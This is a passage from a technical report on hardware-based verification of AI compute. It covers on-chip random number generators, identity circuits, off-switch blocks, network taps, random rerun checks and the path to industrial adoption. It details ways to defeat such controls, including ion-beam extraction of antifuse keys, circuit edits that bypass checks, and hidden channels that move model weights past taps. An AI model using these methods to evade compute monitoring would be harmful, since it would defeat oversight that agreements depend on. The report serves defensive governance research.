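where *q* is the drift as a fraction of the period. At *q* = 0.5 the loss is negligible. If the real chip's ring had only a quarter of the expected noise, *q* would be 0.125 and each bit would hold about 0.68 bits of unpredictability, leaving about 87 in the whole nonce. Petrie's scheme could survive that, but a designer who had measured the noise only on an FPGA wouldn't know how much of the margin was gone.

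On an FPGA, the ring oscillator runs through lookup tables and programmable wiring, so its measured period and noise reflect the FPGA. An old-node chip gives real figures for its own process. Rings on smaller nodes are faster and can gather randomness sooner, but they also sit among billions of switching transistors. Regular interference from a neighbouring circuit's clock grows in proportion to sampling time, while random noise grows only with its square root, so the interference can eventually dominate. Nearby rings can also synchronise, a particular risk for a chip with thousands of them. A university can use an FPGA to check the logic that tests the generator's output and shuts the block down if the output looks regular, but the accelerator's maker would have to measure the noise again.

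### Identity circuits

An identity circuit, or physical unclonable function, derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences. It might compare pairs of transistors that should be identical and record which one switches first. The chip does not store the key when the power is off, so reading its fuses would not reveal it.

The differences between neighbouring transistors follow a well-known rule:

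*σ*(Δ*V*) = *A*/√(*WL*)

Here Δ*V* is the difference in their switching voltages, *W* and *L* are the transistor's width and length, and *A* is a constant of the process. Halving both dimensions doubles the typical difference, which should make a smaller chip easier to identify. But factories moved to fins with few added impurities at about 16 nm, which reduced one of the main causes of variation. Lower supply voltages also leave less room for noise, and some pairs drift as the transistors age.

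The most important result is the error rate, the share of bits that differ from one reading to the next. If a group stores each bit of a 256-bit key in 15 pairs and takes a majority vote, the circuit gets the key wrong about once in 21,000 attempts at a 5 percent error rate, and about once in 120 at 10 percent. In a data centre restarting 100,000 accelerators, about 5 chips would fail to recover the key at the lower rate and about 860 at the higher. A university that chose 15 pairs after testing at 180 nm could therefore find the design unusable at 3 nm, even though its logic was correct.

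FPGAs are a poor guide here. Designers can't choose the transistors, and the wiring to the two halves of a pair often differs in length. That difference is the same on every FPGA of the same model, so it can't be used to tell individual chips apart.

### Can an attacker read keys out of fuses?

Older fuses are easy to read. A microscope shows whether a laser has cut a metal link, and an electron microscope shows which metal or silicon fuses have blown. Many modern chips use antifuses instead. Programming one breaks down an insulating layer about a nanometre thick, and most microscopes can't resolve the damage. Synopsys, which supplied the RP2350's antifuse memory, advertised that physical attack was "virtually impossible".

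In *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (2025), Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues at the security company IOActive showed that secrets stored in antifuses can be read out. A programmed antifuse conducts and an intact one doesn't, so the two look different when an ion beam puts charge on them, and the team didn't have to see the damage itself. After practising on blank chips, they needed one target chip, a day of preparation and a few hours on the ion-beam machine.

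The saving is large. A commercial laboratory had quoted slightly over $3,000 to slice out and image one specimen, so reading a 256-bit key would cost more than $750,000 if each bit needed its own specimen. A university charges commercial users $200 an hour for an ion-beam machine and $165 an hour for an operator, so four hours would cost $1,460, plus the cost of preparation.

The method shows only whether at least one of two neighbouring bits is set. If each pair holds one bit from each of two random 256-bit keys, about 64 pairs read as zero and reveal both bits. In the other 192, each bit has a 2/3 chance of being one, which leaves about 176 bits of uncertainty in each key, far too much to guess. If the neighbouring row is blank, the attacker gets the whole key, and Zonenberg and colleagues expect many real products to be laid out like that. Storing the opposite value beside each bit makes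 every pair read the same. The RP2350's users can do this without new silicon, though the team expects someone to get round this defence eventually.

IOActive (2025) considers it highly likely that all products with the same Synopsys memory family on TSMC's 40 nm process are vulnerable. Zonenberg and colleagues argue that the physics applies to many factories and nodes, but they tested only one. A search of arXiv found no test on a FinFET process, though unpublished ones may exist. A smaller node probably gives only modest protection, because the method images the contacts above the antifuses. Even on advanced processes, these contacts are tens of nanometres apart, which a good microscope can easily resolve.

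The method strips away the wiring above the memory, which destroys the chip, so the value of a stolen key depends on what the key is for. An attacker who read the secret from one of Petrie's AES blocks would have the licence key for a chip that no longer runs, and would gain nothing if every chip had its own key. But an attacker who recovered an accelerator's signing key this way could produce false usage reports in its name until someone came to look for the chip. At any node, it makes sense to follow Zonenberg and colleagues' recommendation to use separate keys for every device and public-key methods that avoid storing long-lived secrets.

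### Do features below 7 nm defeat editing tools?

Engineers can use a focused ion beam to cut a wire in a finished chip or deposit a new one, for example to bypass a check. Petrie argues, without reporting a test, that this is impractical on processes below 7 nm because their features are smaller than the resolution of the most common editing tools, which use gallium ions.

The comparison relies partly on the node's name, which is much smaller than the spacing between wires. Neighbouring wires are 36 nm apart from centre to centre in the 5 nm generation, and still 22 nm apart in imec's 2 nm design kit. A gallium beam can be focused to several nanometres, so it is no wider than the wires. But its edges are blurred and its ions scatter, so the damage spreads beyond the spot. Cutting one wire without damaging its neighbours gets harder at each node, but there is no sharp limit at 7 nm.

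Better tools also exist, such as helium beams, which can be focused to around a nanometre but remove material slowly. *Roadmap for focused ion beam technologies* (2023) reports that chip makers used ion beams to debug new products, including by editing circuits from the back of the chip, while the leading node went from 22 nm to 3 nm. Tool suppliers therefore have paying customers for each improvement. A state with its own chip industry or a friendly chip company could expect to get such machines. None of these works shows an edit that disables a governance feature on a leading-edge accelerator.

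Petrie's argument from the number of edits is better. Suppose an attacker must bypass 5,000 of a chip's 10,000 blocks, and each edit takes an hour of machine time at $200 an hour. One chip would take seven months and cost $1 million. Ten thousand chips would cost $10 billion and occupy 5,700 machines for a year. Even at six minutes per edit, they would cost $1 billion, the whole budget. Edits can also damage the chip. If each edit has a 99.9 percent chance of leaving the chip working, fewer than 1 percent of chips would survive all 5,000.

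These figures barely depend on the node. A chip with a single switch, like Forzani's, needs one edit, so editing 10,000 chips would take 10,000 machine hours and cost $2 million plus preparation. A chip with thousands of blocks would also need only one edit if all the blocks relied on one shared wire. A university could test for that weakness in an old-node layout by searching for the smallest set of cuts that unlocks the chip.

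### Meshes and enclosures

A tamper-sensing mesh is a pattern of fine wires over a chip or around a box. Cutting or shorting a wire triggers a circuit that erases the keys. An enclosure works only if

*t*<sub>detect</sub> + *t*<sub>erase</sub> < *t*<sub>reach</sub>

where *t*<sub>reach</sub> is the time an attacker needs to get from the mesh to the key. The erasing time can be longer than it looks. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) warns that memory can hold a trace of its old contents after a tamper sensor has erased it, and that an attacker who reads it before the trace fades has beaten the enclosure. Lee and colleagues add that a secret left in the same on-chip memory cells can leave an imprint on them.

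How long the trace lasts depends on the memory cell, the process and the temperature, so an erasure test on an FPGA covers only the FPGA's memory. Smaller transistors generally leak more, which should make the trace fade faster at room temperature, but an attacker can slow the fading by cooling the chip.

The enclosure hardly depends on the process node. A university could build a full-size box, put a heater inside to stand in for the accelerator, and invite other laboratories to break in. The heater matters because an accelerator gives off a kilowatt or more, and its coolant has to get in and out. A box that works around a 50-watt FPGA board might have no room for coolant pipes, each of which gives an attacker a possible way in.

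An FPGA board can also make memory probing look like a bigger weakness than it would be in an accelerator. The board's memory usually sits in separate modules, and an attacker can probe the wires that connect them to the FPGA. An accelerator's stacked memory is in the same package as the processor, and Lee and colleagues note that some threat models treat it as trusted for that reason.

### What changes when power comes from the back?

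Courdesses and Ledger Donjon both sent their lasers through the back of the chip because metal layers cover the front. Ion-beam editing from the back relies on the same access. AMD's and NVIDIA's current accelerators still have bare silicon on the back, because TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm processes deliver power from the front. Intel's 18A process and imec's 2 nm design kit put the power wires on the back.

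Those wires would block much of the light and obstruct a beam. An attacker would have to remove some of them, but the transistors underneath need them to run. Cutting a small window may still be possible, because a power network has many parallel paths. Chip makers will also lose their view of the transistors and will need new tools for finding faults, which attackers may later be able to rent. Voltage glitching could get easier, because shorter, thicker power wires put less resistance between the supply and the transistors, so a glitch might reach them more intact. All of this is inference, and researchers can't test it with a design kit for virtual chips.

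### Physical security by platform

In the table, "measured" means researchers have tested that kind of chip, or industry routinely does what the entry describes. "Inferred" means the entry follows from physics or from tests on another kind of chip. "Unknown" means the evidence above does not settle the point.

| Property | FPGA | Old node | Advanced node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-channel leakage | Measured: users of a shared FPGA have spied on one another's circuits | Measured at 40 nm: no key recovered from Raspberry Pi's protected AES by early 2026 | Inferred: weaker signal, but masking needs a new test |
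| Random number generators | Inferred: a test shows the FPGA's own noise | Inferred: a test gives real noise, for that process only | Inferred: faster rings, more interference |
| Identity circuits | Inferred: a test covers the error correction, not the error rate | Inferred: real error rate, for that process only | Unknown: variation and noise pull in different directions |
| Response to a given fault | Inferred: same RTL, same response, except in memory and analogue parts | Measured at 40 nm: several firmware gaps | Inferred: the same gaps would remain |
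| Ease of causing a fault | Inferred: a slow clock hides weaknesses | Measured at 40 nm: voltage, electromagnetic and laser attacks all worked | Inferred: lasers less precise, timing margins smaller |
| Reading keys from fuses | Inferred: a test covers the FPGA maker's memory | Measured at 40 nm: readable within days | Unknown: expected to work, no FinFET test found |
| Circuit editing | Inferred: a test covers the FPGA maker's layout | Measured: chip makers do it to debug products | Unknown for governance features: harder per edit, no sharp limit at 7 nm |
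| Meshes and enclosures | Inferred: the box carries over if heat and size match, but key erasure does not | Inferred: the same | Inferred: erasure needs a test on the final memory |
| Power from the back of the chip | Inferred: no evidence from chips powered from the front | Inferred: the same | Unknown: blocks light and beams, may help voltage glitches |

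## Does the verification device need to be on the leading-edge chip at all?

A university cannot fully test a tamper sensor or a random number generator for a 3 nm accelerator without 3 nm silicon. It could avoid this problem if a separate chip, such as an FPGA or a chip made on an older process, did the verification. But a separate chip is easier to bypass than a device inside the accelerator, and it has to make up for the parts of the accelerator's work that it cannot observe.

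### Where could the device go?

*Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the technical volume of a three-part report on guarantee processors, compares locations ranging from software on the server to a block on the accelerator's own die. The table adds the network taps discussed below. Its middle column is inferred from the amount of data each device would have to handle.

| Placement | Silicon it needs | What it can observe |
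|---|---|---|
| Software on the server's CPU | None | Which programs and data the server loaded, as signed by its security functions |
| New accelerator firmware | None | Memory, instructions and internal counters |
| Block on the accelerator die | The accelerator's own node, now 2 or 3 nm | Signals that never leave the chip |
| Separate die in the same package | An older node, if it is fast enough for the data path | Whatever passes through it, and possibly memory |
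| Inside the memory stacks | The memory maker's process | The model's weights and intermediate results |
| Network card | Probably an advanced node or a large FPGA | Traffic between servers, and memory through direct reads |
| Management module or plug-in card | An old node or a small FPGA | Power use and board status, and possibly memory |
| Tap outside the server | An FPGA | Traffic on the tapped link |

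A verification block on the accelerator die is hard to tamper with. The same masks print the block and the accelerator, so nobody could divert accelerators to a secret buyer before the block was added. But Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerator makers would need one to four years to add it to all leading designs. Using figures from the research institute Epoch AI, they allow another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older accelerators to stop being useful for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

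They consider the network card the most promising place for an outside group to start. It already carries the traffic between servers, and Amazon fits its own card to NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, so replacing it is practical. But the GPUs within such a rack exchange data over links that bypass the card. To check work that stays inside the rack, the card would have to read the GPUs' memory directly. NVIDIA's confidential computing currently blocks such reads, and an attacker might fake them because they pass through several other components.

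A management module is easier to replace because it plugs into a standard connector and hardly affects performance. It can measure power use, but it isn't on the main data path, so an attacker can more easily feed it false readings. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing guarantee-processor prototype that relies on high-resolution power measurements. A university could build such a device from ordinary parts.

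The closer the device is to the accelerator's die, the faster it has to be. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its memory, 900 with other GPUs in the same group and 128 over the connection that leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting these streams would take about 11, 3 and 0.5 percent of the H100's computing power.

They would also like the guarantee processor to recompute some of the accelerator's results, ideally as fast as one of the 192 processing units on NVIDIA's Blackwell. Blackwell has about 208 billion transistors, roughly a billion per unit. At 130 nm, a billion transistors would cover about 1,000 mm², more than the largest area that can be printed in one exposure, and would run far more slowly. An old-node guarantee processor could therefore recompute only a much smaller sample.

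### Network taps, random checks and a guarded building

Naci Cankaya's 2026 working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* makes a detailed case for verification without new chips. He wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. He assumes that rival states will never trust each other's chips and that no inspection can prove a chip free of hidden circuits. He wants the system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent, and to be deployed within weeks or months. Only parts already on sale could meet that schedule.

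Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot. A network tap sits on the link that connects a group of servers to the outside. As the question and answer pass, the tap computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, for each group of packets. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the data centre's owner keeps the full record.

Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The owner must bring the matching data into an isolated room inside the data centre, along with the model and a record of how it ran. Three small computer clusters, one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party, check the data against the hashes and run the model again. If all three agree that the record is correct, little more than a confirmation leaves the room. If the owner can't produce the data, it fails the check. A rerun that gives a different answer, or a disagreement between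 the clusters, leads to an investigation.

The tap would be an FPGA that runs no software, so an attacker would have no program to subvert. It would read packet headers but never interpret the contents. The owner doesn't have to trust it, because a passive splitter made of fused glass fibres gives the owner a copy of everything the tap sends. The owner recomputes the hashes and would notice any extra data. The owner's equipment then retransmits the hashes on a fixed or random schedule, which stops the tap from signalling through the timing or brightness of its light. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that the owner passed the hashes on unchanged.

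An owner might try to get data past the tap by hiding it in packet headers, where the sender can choose some of the numbers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that overwrites those numbers with random ones. Each side commits to a random number before it learns the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side controls the result.

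Random checks let a slow device police a fast data centre. If a fraction *p* of workloads breaks the rules and the verifier checks *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *p* at 0.1 percent, 3,000 checks give a 95 percent chance of catching at least one violation, and that number of checks doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. Hashing has to keep pace with the link, but the reruns can happen slowly and long afterwards.

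The remaining 0.1 percent can still be a lot of computing. Cankaya gives the example of 200,000 GPUs handling about 17 billion requests a day, of which 0.1 percent is 17 million. If the verifier checked 3,000 requests every day for a month and found nothing, it could rule out a steady rate of more than about 570,000 bad requests a day with the same confidence. The calculation assumes that checking a bad request always exposes it, but a false record is much easier to expose than a genuine answer put to a forbidden use.

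The rerun also has to match exactly. GPUs round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, so the owner has to record the hardware type, software versions, batch size and how it divided the work between chips. If the verifier accepted small differences, the owner could hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token would remain available for hidden data. For 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens per second, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a 1-terabyte model in under three days.

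Guards replace much of the tamper resistance that an on-chip design needs. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, everyone who enters, the devices they touch and the taps' cabling. Inspectors would also check components at random. Seals and identity circuits can help, but he does not rely on them alone. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* estimates that the materials for enclosures, sensors and jamming equipment would cost less than 1 percent as much as the cluster. The guards' wages would be extra.

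A guarded tap doesn't have to survive a week in an attacker's laboratory, so the unanswered questions about tampering at 3 nm matter less. However, attackers could still practise on a copy, and would use an attack on the real system only after it had worked reliably there.

### How fast can a tap hash?

Links between racks in AI data centres run at 100 to 800 gigabits per second, and 1,600-gigabit links are arriving this year. The engineering company Amodo Design tried to hash the traffic on a 400-gigabit link with equipment anyone can buy. The table gives the results from Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* and the speed of a software simulation by Cankaya and colleagues. A frame is one unit of data on the link.

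| Hardware | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Server with a 32-core processor | Frames of 64 to 512 bytes | Too slow with every hash tested |
| Same server | Frames of 1,500 bytes or more | Kept up, using hashes that need a secret key |
| Same server | BLAKE3, a hash that needs no key | Kept up only with 9,000-byte frames |
| NVIDIA BlueField-3 network processor | Built-in encryption circuit | Levelled off at about 162 gigabits per second |
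| Simulated gateway in Python | Hashing and rewriting headers | About 39 megabits per second |

A second machine generated the server's traffic, so the test did not cover the mixture of traffic in a working data centre. The BlueField was slow because it had to copy each frame out of memory and back again.

The successful result depends on the key being secret. But in Cankaya's design, the owner also needs the key, to recompute every hash and check that the tap isn't leaking data. An owner who knows the key can construct two different messages with the same hash under AES-GMAC, one of the fast methods that Amodo tested. The verifier could change the key every few seconds and reveal the old one only after the hashes had arrived. The owner would then discover a leak a few seconds late.

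Packet size is another difficulty. Cankaya and colleagues expect chatbot answers to leave the data centre in packets of about 200 bytes, because the service wraps and sends each token separately. A 100-gigabit link full of such packets carries about 62 million a second, roughly twice as many as the server handled at 400 gigabits with 1,500-byte frames. A server that passed the 400-gigabit test might therefore fail on a 100-gigabit link.

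Few links cross the boundary. At 200 bytes per token, the 200,000 GPUs in the example above would send out 640 gigabits per second, which fits on seven 100-gigabit links. A few racks of equipment could probably cover this and any other traffic. Monitoring the links inside the data centre would be a much larger job. Amodo considers it impractical to put a server on every link when a verifier has to cover more than 10,000 links, and expects some schemes to need an FPGA or a custom chip.

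No FPGA version had been tested when Amodo published its results in July 2026, but hashing the traffic on one link looks manageable. A simple circuit for SHA-3, a standard hash, processes 136 bytes in 24 clock cycles, or about 1.1 gigabytes per second at 200 MHz. A 400-gigabit link would therefore need about 44 of these circuits. Rubin's links to other GPUs would need more than 3,000 for each GPU.

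An outside device can also limit traffic without recording it. Training across many GPUs depends on fast links between them, while running a finished model (inference) often needs much less bandwidth. According to MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Amodo has prototyped bandwidth limits on the network processors in server trays, and MIRI's experiments with accelerators showed that such limits affect training and inference differently. A limiter doesn't have to hash anything, but it reveals less about which model is running than a device that records traffic.

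### Is an older chip easier to trust?

An FPGA saves a university the cost of a tapeout, but it is not old-node silicon. AMD makes its Versal FPGAs on a 7 nm process, with fast link circuits that would be extremely difficult to build at 130 nm. Anyone who relies on an FPGA also has to trust its maker, as with ShEF.

Petrie and Aarne give several reasons to think that FPGAs are easier to trust than other chips. Anyone can audit the configuration file, and the regular structure of an FPGA may make physical inspection easier. Users can also load different configurations that do the same job, so a saboteur at the factory wouldn't know which lookup table would later hold an important part of the circuit. Varying the configuration protects the programmable logic better than the fixed parts, because a hidden circuit in the configuration loader or a link transceiver would stay in the same place.

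Cankaya uses redundancy to deal with this. Taps from different supply chains would hash the same traffic, and a disagreement would expose a faulty or malicious one. If each of three taps had an independent 10 percent chance of containing a back door, the chance that all three did would be 0.1 percent. The chances are not independent if all three taps use the same vendor's transceivers, or if one factory made all their chips. For the devices a state relies on, he trusts only chips the state has made and assembled itself. Few states could do that at 7 nm, but many more have a factory that can make 130 nm chips.

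Older chips also have larger features, which inspectors can see more easily. In 2023 the hardware designer Andrew Huang published a way to photograph a chip's circuits through its back while it is still attached to a circuit board. The method uses infrared light and an infrared camera, and it requires a package that leaves the chip's back exposed.

The 1 µm wavelength that makes laser attacks imprecise also limits the detail in the image. A simple gate in the SKY130 kit covers about 4 µm², so the image can show individual gates, though not their transistors. At 22 nm a gate covers about 0.5 µm², and the image mostly shows the size and position of larger blocks. An image at that scale would probably reveal an extra processor but not a few altered gates.

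Huang's Baochip-1x, a small processor made at 22 nm, is designed for this kind of inspection. CrossBar, a memory technology company, was already having a security chip made, and Huang added an open processor core to the design, so he didn't pay for a tapeout of his own. Most of the chip's RTL is public, but the internal bus, the USB interface circuit and the analogue parts, such as the clock generator, voltage regulators and connection pads, remain closed. An inspector can compare the open blocks with their published code but has to trust the rest.

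Inspection has limits on old nodes too. Cankaya cites researchers who hid a flaw in a circuit by changing the dopants, the impurities that make silicon conduct, without adding a gate or changing the layout. An infrared photograph of the circuit would look normal. The defence is to test the finished chip's behaviour as well as inspect its appearance, which is easier when the chip is small.

Nuclear inspectors faced this problem long before AI. They need a radiation measurement to confirm that a container holds a warhead, but the full measurement would reveal design secrets. An instrument called an information barrier therefore takes the measurement and reports only a yes or no. One such system, CIVET, ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect. Another, TRIS, used custom hardware for a single operation. According to Cankaya, three decades of work have produced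 no mutually trusted electronics more complex than very small custom chips.

In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built an information barrier around the 6502, a processor from 1975 that powered the Apple II. The chip's designers could not have known that anyone would use it to inspect warheads decades later, so a back door for that purpose is very unlikely. It has only a few thousand transistors, with features several micrometres wide, and hobbyists have reconstructed its whole circuit from photographs. An inspector could protect against sabotage at the factory by buying old stock that predates the agreement, but someone could still swap the chip later.

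The 6502 runs at about 1 MHz, so a 400-gigabit link would deliver 50,000 bytes in each of its clock cycles. Radiation measurements produce far less data, so a very slow processor is sufficient for them. Some jobs in an AI verification system also need little speed. Cankaya proposes a small trusted device that gives a challenged workload to an untrusted GPU and compares the GPU's result with the one the owner claimed. The device keeps the claimed result secret from the GPU, so the GPU can't copy it.

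An FPGA prototype of TrustGuard, a related checker, took 3,543 lines of hardware code. A university could have a device of that kind made with an open 130 nm design kit. That chip could be the finished device, so attack tests on it would apply directly to what inspectors use, without the earlier difficulties of transferring results to a 3 nm accelerator.

### What does an outside device miss?

A tap at the boundary records what enters and leaves the data centre, so it can't detect a secret training run if the model stays inside. Cankaya and colleagues aim to stop the owner from getting the results out, and they leave detecting secret work to other methods. Their approach is strongest when the results are large. If a hidden channel carries 1 kilobit per second, a 1-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leave, but a 10-kilobyte summary of a research discovery would take 80 seconds.

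The verifier would need evidence from closer to the chips to detect the computation itself. Taps on the links between GPUs could record training traffic, but these links are the fastest in the building. The verifier could also fill a server's memory with random data, leaving little space for a hidden model, and ask for parts of that data at unpredictable moments. The server could cheat by storing the data elsewhere and fetching it when asked. Cankaya estimates that fetching it would take 1 to 2 microseconds, compared with 70 to 200 nanoseconds for local memory. He knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can detect this difference between servers.

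Even if the building is guarded, the owner might use radio signals, power lines or sound to get data past the taps. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to keep such channels below kilobits per second, but not to close them completely. Inspectors also need access to every declared site, and neither taps nor guards can find an undeclared data centre.

Outside devices are weakest when a state decides to leave the agreement. Petrie and Aarne distinguish checking past work, for which evidence of tampering is enough, from guaranteeing future behaviour, for which tampering has to disable the accelerator. If the owner expelled the inspectors and cut the taps' cables, the other state would know at once, but the accelerators would keep running at full speed. An off-switch block on each chip would stop them when their licences ran out, if the owner couldn't bypass it.

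## How could a university result reach a leading-edge accelerator?

An off-switch that must keep working after the inspectors leave has to be on the accelerator, and only the accelerator's maker can put it there. A university design would probably reach a leading-edge accelerator in five steps. The costs in the table are based on the academic prices given earlier, with €50,000 for each step that takes two researchers five months.

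| Step | What it newly proves | Rough cost | Rough time | Who can take it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open RTL | Other people can read the logic and rerun its tests | €50,000 | 5 months | Any university group |
| FPGA demonstration | The logic works with real software for trillions of cycles | €50,000 and a board | 5 months | Any university group |
| Old-node test chip | How sensors, random number generators and key storage behave on that process, and under attack | €57,000 at 65 nm | A year or so | Universities, through a broker |
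| Advanced-node test block | The block's real speed, size and noise in a modern process | €99,000 at 7 nm | A year or so | Universities that the factory approves |
| Integration | No computation gets round the block, and the accelerator keeps its clock speed | Small beside the accelerator's own budget, but tens of millions of dollars for a separate chip | 1 to 4 years | Accelerator makers |

A group could therefore reach the 7 nm test block for about €256,000. The costs and who can do the work both change abruptly at integration. Two projects with university roots have got past that point, by different routes.

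### Morello: public money and a willing processor company

CHERI, a project of the University of Cambridge and the US research institute SRI International, changes how a processor handles pointers, the numbers that tell a program where its data is in memory. On an ordinary processor, a faulty program can follow a pointer to data it should not access. A CHERI processor stores each pointer with the range of memory it may reach, and clears a hidden tag if software alters the pointer improperly.

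Work on CHERI began in 2010, and DARPA eventually put more than $30 million into it. Arm, which designs the processors in most phones, joined in 2014. By 2015 the researchers had an early FPGA prototype, but Watson, Moore and colleagues recall in *Arm releases experimental CHERI-enabled Morello board* that they still didn't know whether the idea would fit an industrial processor.

Testing CHERI in a commercial server processor required a company that owned one. In 2019 the UK government launched a programme called Digital Security by Design with £70 million of public money and an expected £117 million from industry. Arm, Microsoft and Google were among the companies involved, according to Watson, Moore and colleagues (2019). The *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025) from UKRI, the UK's public research funder, puts the public grant for the prototype at £37.5 million. Arm was the industrial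 lead, and Cambridge and Edinburgh were the academic leads. Arm added CHERI to its Neoverse N1, a design already used in cloud companies' servers, and released boards with the resulting 7 nm chip, Morello, in 2022.

The grant was worth about $50 million, the bottom of SemiAnalysis's cost range for a start-up's 7 nm chip. It covered five years of work, and Arm also spent its own money.

Morello ran at 2.5 GHz, the speed Arm had aimed for. An FPGA could not have shown this, and an accelerator maker would want the same kind of evidence about a usage meter. The researchers also got their operating system and applications running within weeks of receiving the first chips. On FPGAs, CHERI had isolated parts of a program from one another with less than a tenth of the overhead of the usual method, but Watson and colleagues did not assume this would hold on Morello and listed it as a hypothesis to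 test.

Morello worked but did not lead to a product. The original plan was for Arm to include CHERI in a standard design, and for CHERI to spread from there to phones. In 2025 UKRI considered this unlikely in the medium term, because too much existing software would need changes and no major supplier was asking for them. Nobody was selling a CHERI product in July 2025, although UKRI expected one within months.

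CHERI's likelier market is now small processors for industrial equipment and connected devices. Microsoft adapted CHERI to a microcontroller in 2022, and the UK programme paid for test boards based on that work. DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, offers up to £3 million to companies developing CHERI chips and up to £1.5 million for a contractor to find the first customers (*CHERI technology for cyber security*, 2025). *CHERI Secure by Design Managed Deployment Programme* (Ravishankar, 2026) reports that chip vendors, equipment makers, owners and regulators all have to act together.

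A licence check would avoid one of CHERI's problems, since AI developers wouldn't have to rewrite their programs to run on a chip that had one. CHERI's other problem, weak customer demand, would be worse for a licence check. Arm's customers were indifferent to CHERI, but an accelerator maker's customers might avoid a chip that someone else could switch off.

### OpenTitan: a buyer from the start

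OpenTitan, the open-source root of trust, began because Google wanted its own chip for checking firmware. Google had used other companies' security chips since 2009, but by 2014 it had concluded that it needed to control the design because suppliers revealed little or nothing about how their chips worked, according to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025).

Google started the OpenTitan project in 2018 with lowRISC, a non-profit that Cambridge's Department of Computer Science and Technology describes as its spin-out. ETH Zurich was the university partner, and the other partners included chip and storage companies. In December 2020 Google and Nuvoton, a Taiwanese chipmaker, agreed to work on the first chip (Google, *OpenTitan at one year*, 2020).

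| | CHERI and Morello | OpenTitan |
|---|---|---|
| Project starts | 2010 | 2018 |
| Chip company commits | 2014, Arm as research partner | 2020, Nuvoton as manufacturer |
| First chips | 2022 | Early 2024 |
| First product | None by July 2025 | March 2026, in Chromebooks |
| Main known funding | Over $30 million from DARPA, then £37.5 million for the prototype | Google and its partners, total not published |

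OpenTitan's own timeline puts the tapeout in November 2023 and the start of production in February 2025. Google planned to start using the chips in its data centres in 2026.

Much of the effort on OpenTitan went into checking the design. Anyone can load the whole chip onto an FPGA, and the partners also wrote more than 40,000 tests that run every night and cover over 90 percent of the design's code and functions. Google's *OpenTitan RTL freeze* (2023) explains that the partners ordered a small batch of engineering samples before committing to large volumes. By February 2025 the project had 176 contributors and 1.5 million lines of code, a third of them describing hardware. A two-person university group could write a licence checker but could not test it to that standard.

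Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security institute, then tested both the engineering samples and the production chips with laboratory attacks. Jacob Kabakci reports in *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* that the tests led the partners to strengthen the design for future tapeouts.

The finished chip is not entirely open. Dominic Rizzo, one of the project's founders, told Electronic Design's *Open for Business* (2024) that the group filled the remaining gaps with chip companies' proprietary blocks because building its own would have been more trouble than it was worth. Rival states inspecting a guarantee processor would have to decide whether to accept such blocks.

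Governance features may also reach data-centre chips through OpenTitan. Engineers are reusing parts of it in Caliptra, a root of trust that chip designers can build into a larger processor. Ansari notes that Petrie and colleagues recommend OpenTitan or Caliptra as the basis for a guarantee processor. If an accelerator contained Caliptra, its maker could add a licence check to an audited processor already on the die.

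Size would not keep a university result out of a leading-edge accelerator. *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (2024) describes a 22 nm design in which OpenTitan takes up 1.7 mm², or 0.2 percent of the largest area a factory can print in one exposure. It would be smaller at 3 nm.

### What would an accelerator maker need?

Arm could modify its own processor, and Google could buy its own security chip, so neither had to sell a feature that works against the buyer. OpenTitan's ownership transfer function instead lets the buyer control which firmware the chip accepts. Under an international agreement, someone other than the buyer would have to control part of the chip, and NVIDIA or AMD would need to know who held the keys and what would happen if two governments gave conflicting orders.

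Chipmakers would also need a reason to agree. CNAS suggested that the US Commerce Department promise chip companies continued access to export markets if they added specified security features. The promise would cost the government little and could be worth billions to a company that fears losing those sales. It would also reduce the risk of adding the features before rivals do.

A licence check must almost never fail by mistake. A data centre with 100,000 accelerators, each with 10,000 off-switch blocks that check a new licence once a day, would run a billion checks a day. If one check in a million wrongly failed, a thousand blocks would shut down every day, and each could spoil its accelerator's work. Blocks could retry before their licences ran out, but retrying would not fix a permanent fault. A university with fifty test chips could not measure failure rates this low.

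### Why can't outsiders modify an existing GPU?

An outside group could skip the wait for new silicon if it could change the firmware on chips already in use. NVIDIA's H100 prevents this because it runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. If a researcher adds a licence check, the old signature no longer matches and the GPU rejects the firmware. A governance feature needs this protection, because otherwise the chip's owner could remove the licence check.

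Outsiders can't add a circuit to an accelerator either. NVIDIA doesn't publish its accelerators' RTL or layouts, so a university doesn't know which signals the circuit would have to control. Even with the RTL, it couldn't add 40,000 transistors to a finished chip, although an ion beam might cut or join a few wires.

Outside groups can still build on the functions that NVIDIA exposes, but what they build is vulnerable to weaknesses in any component between the accelerator and their own systems. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, describes an early prototype that locates an accelerator by timing its replies to distant servers. The prototype depends on truthful replies from the main processor of the machine that houses the accelerator. Longview would like either signed replies from NVIDIA's hardware or a protected connection between the accelerator and the distant servers.

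### Who pays for governance hardware?

| Source of money | Amount | Purpose | Results to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview, 2025 call for proposals | $2 million to $10 million planned | Prototypes, enclosures and attack tests | No list of grants found |
| Future of Life Institute and another funder, 2024 | About $4 million | Guarantee processors | A blogger found no active projects by early 2026 |
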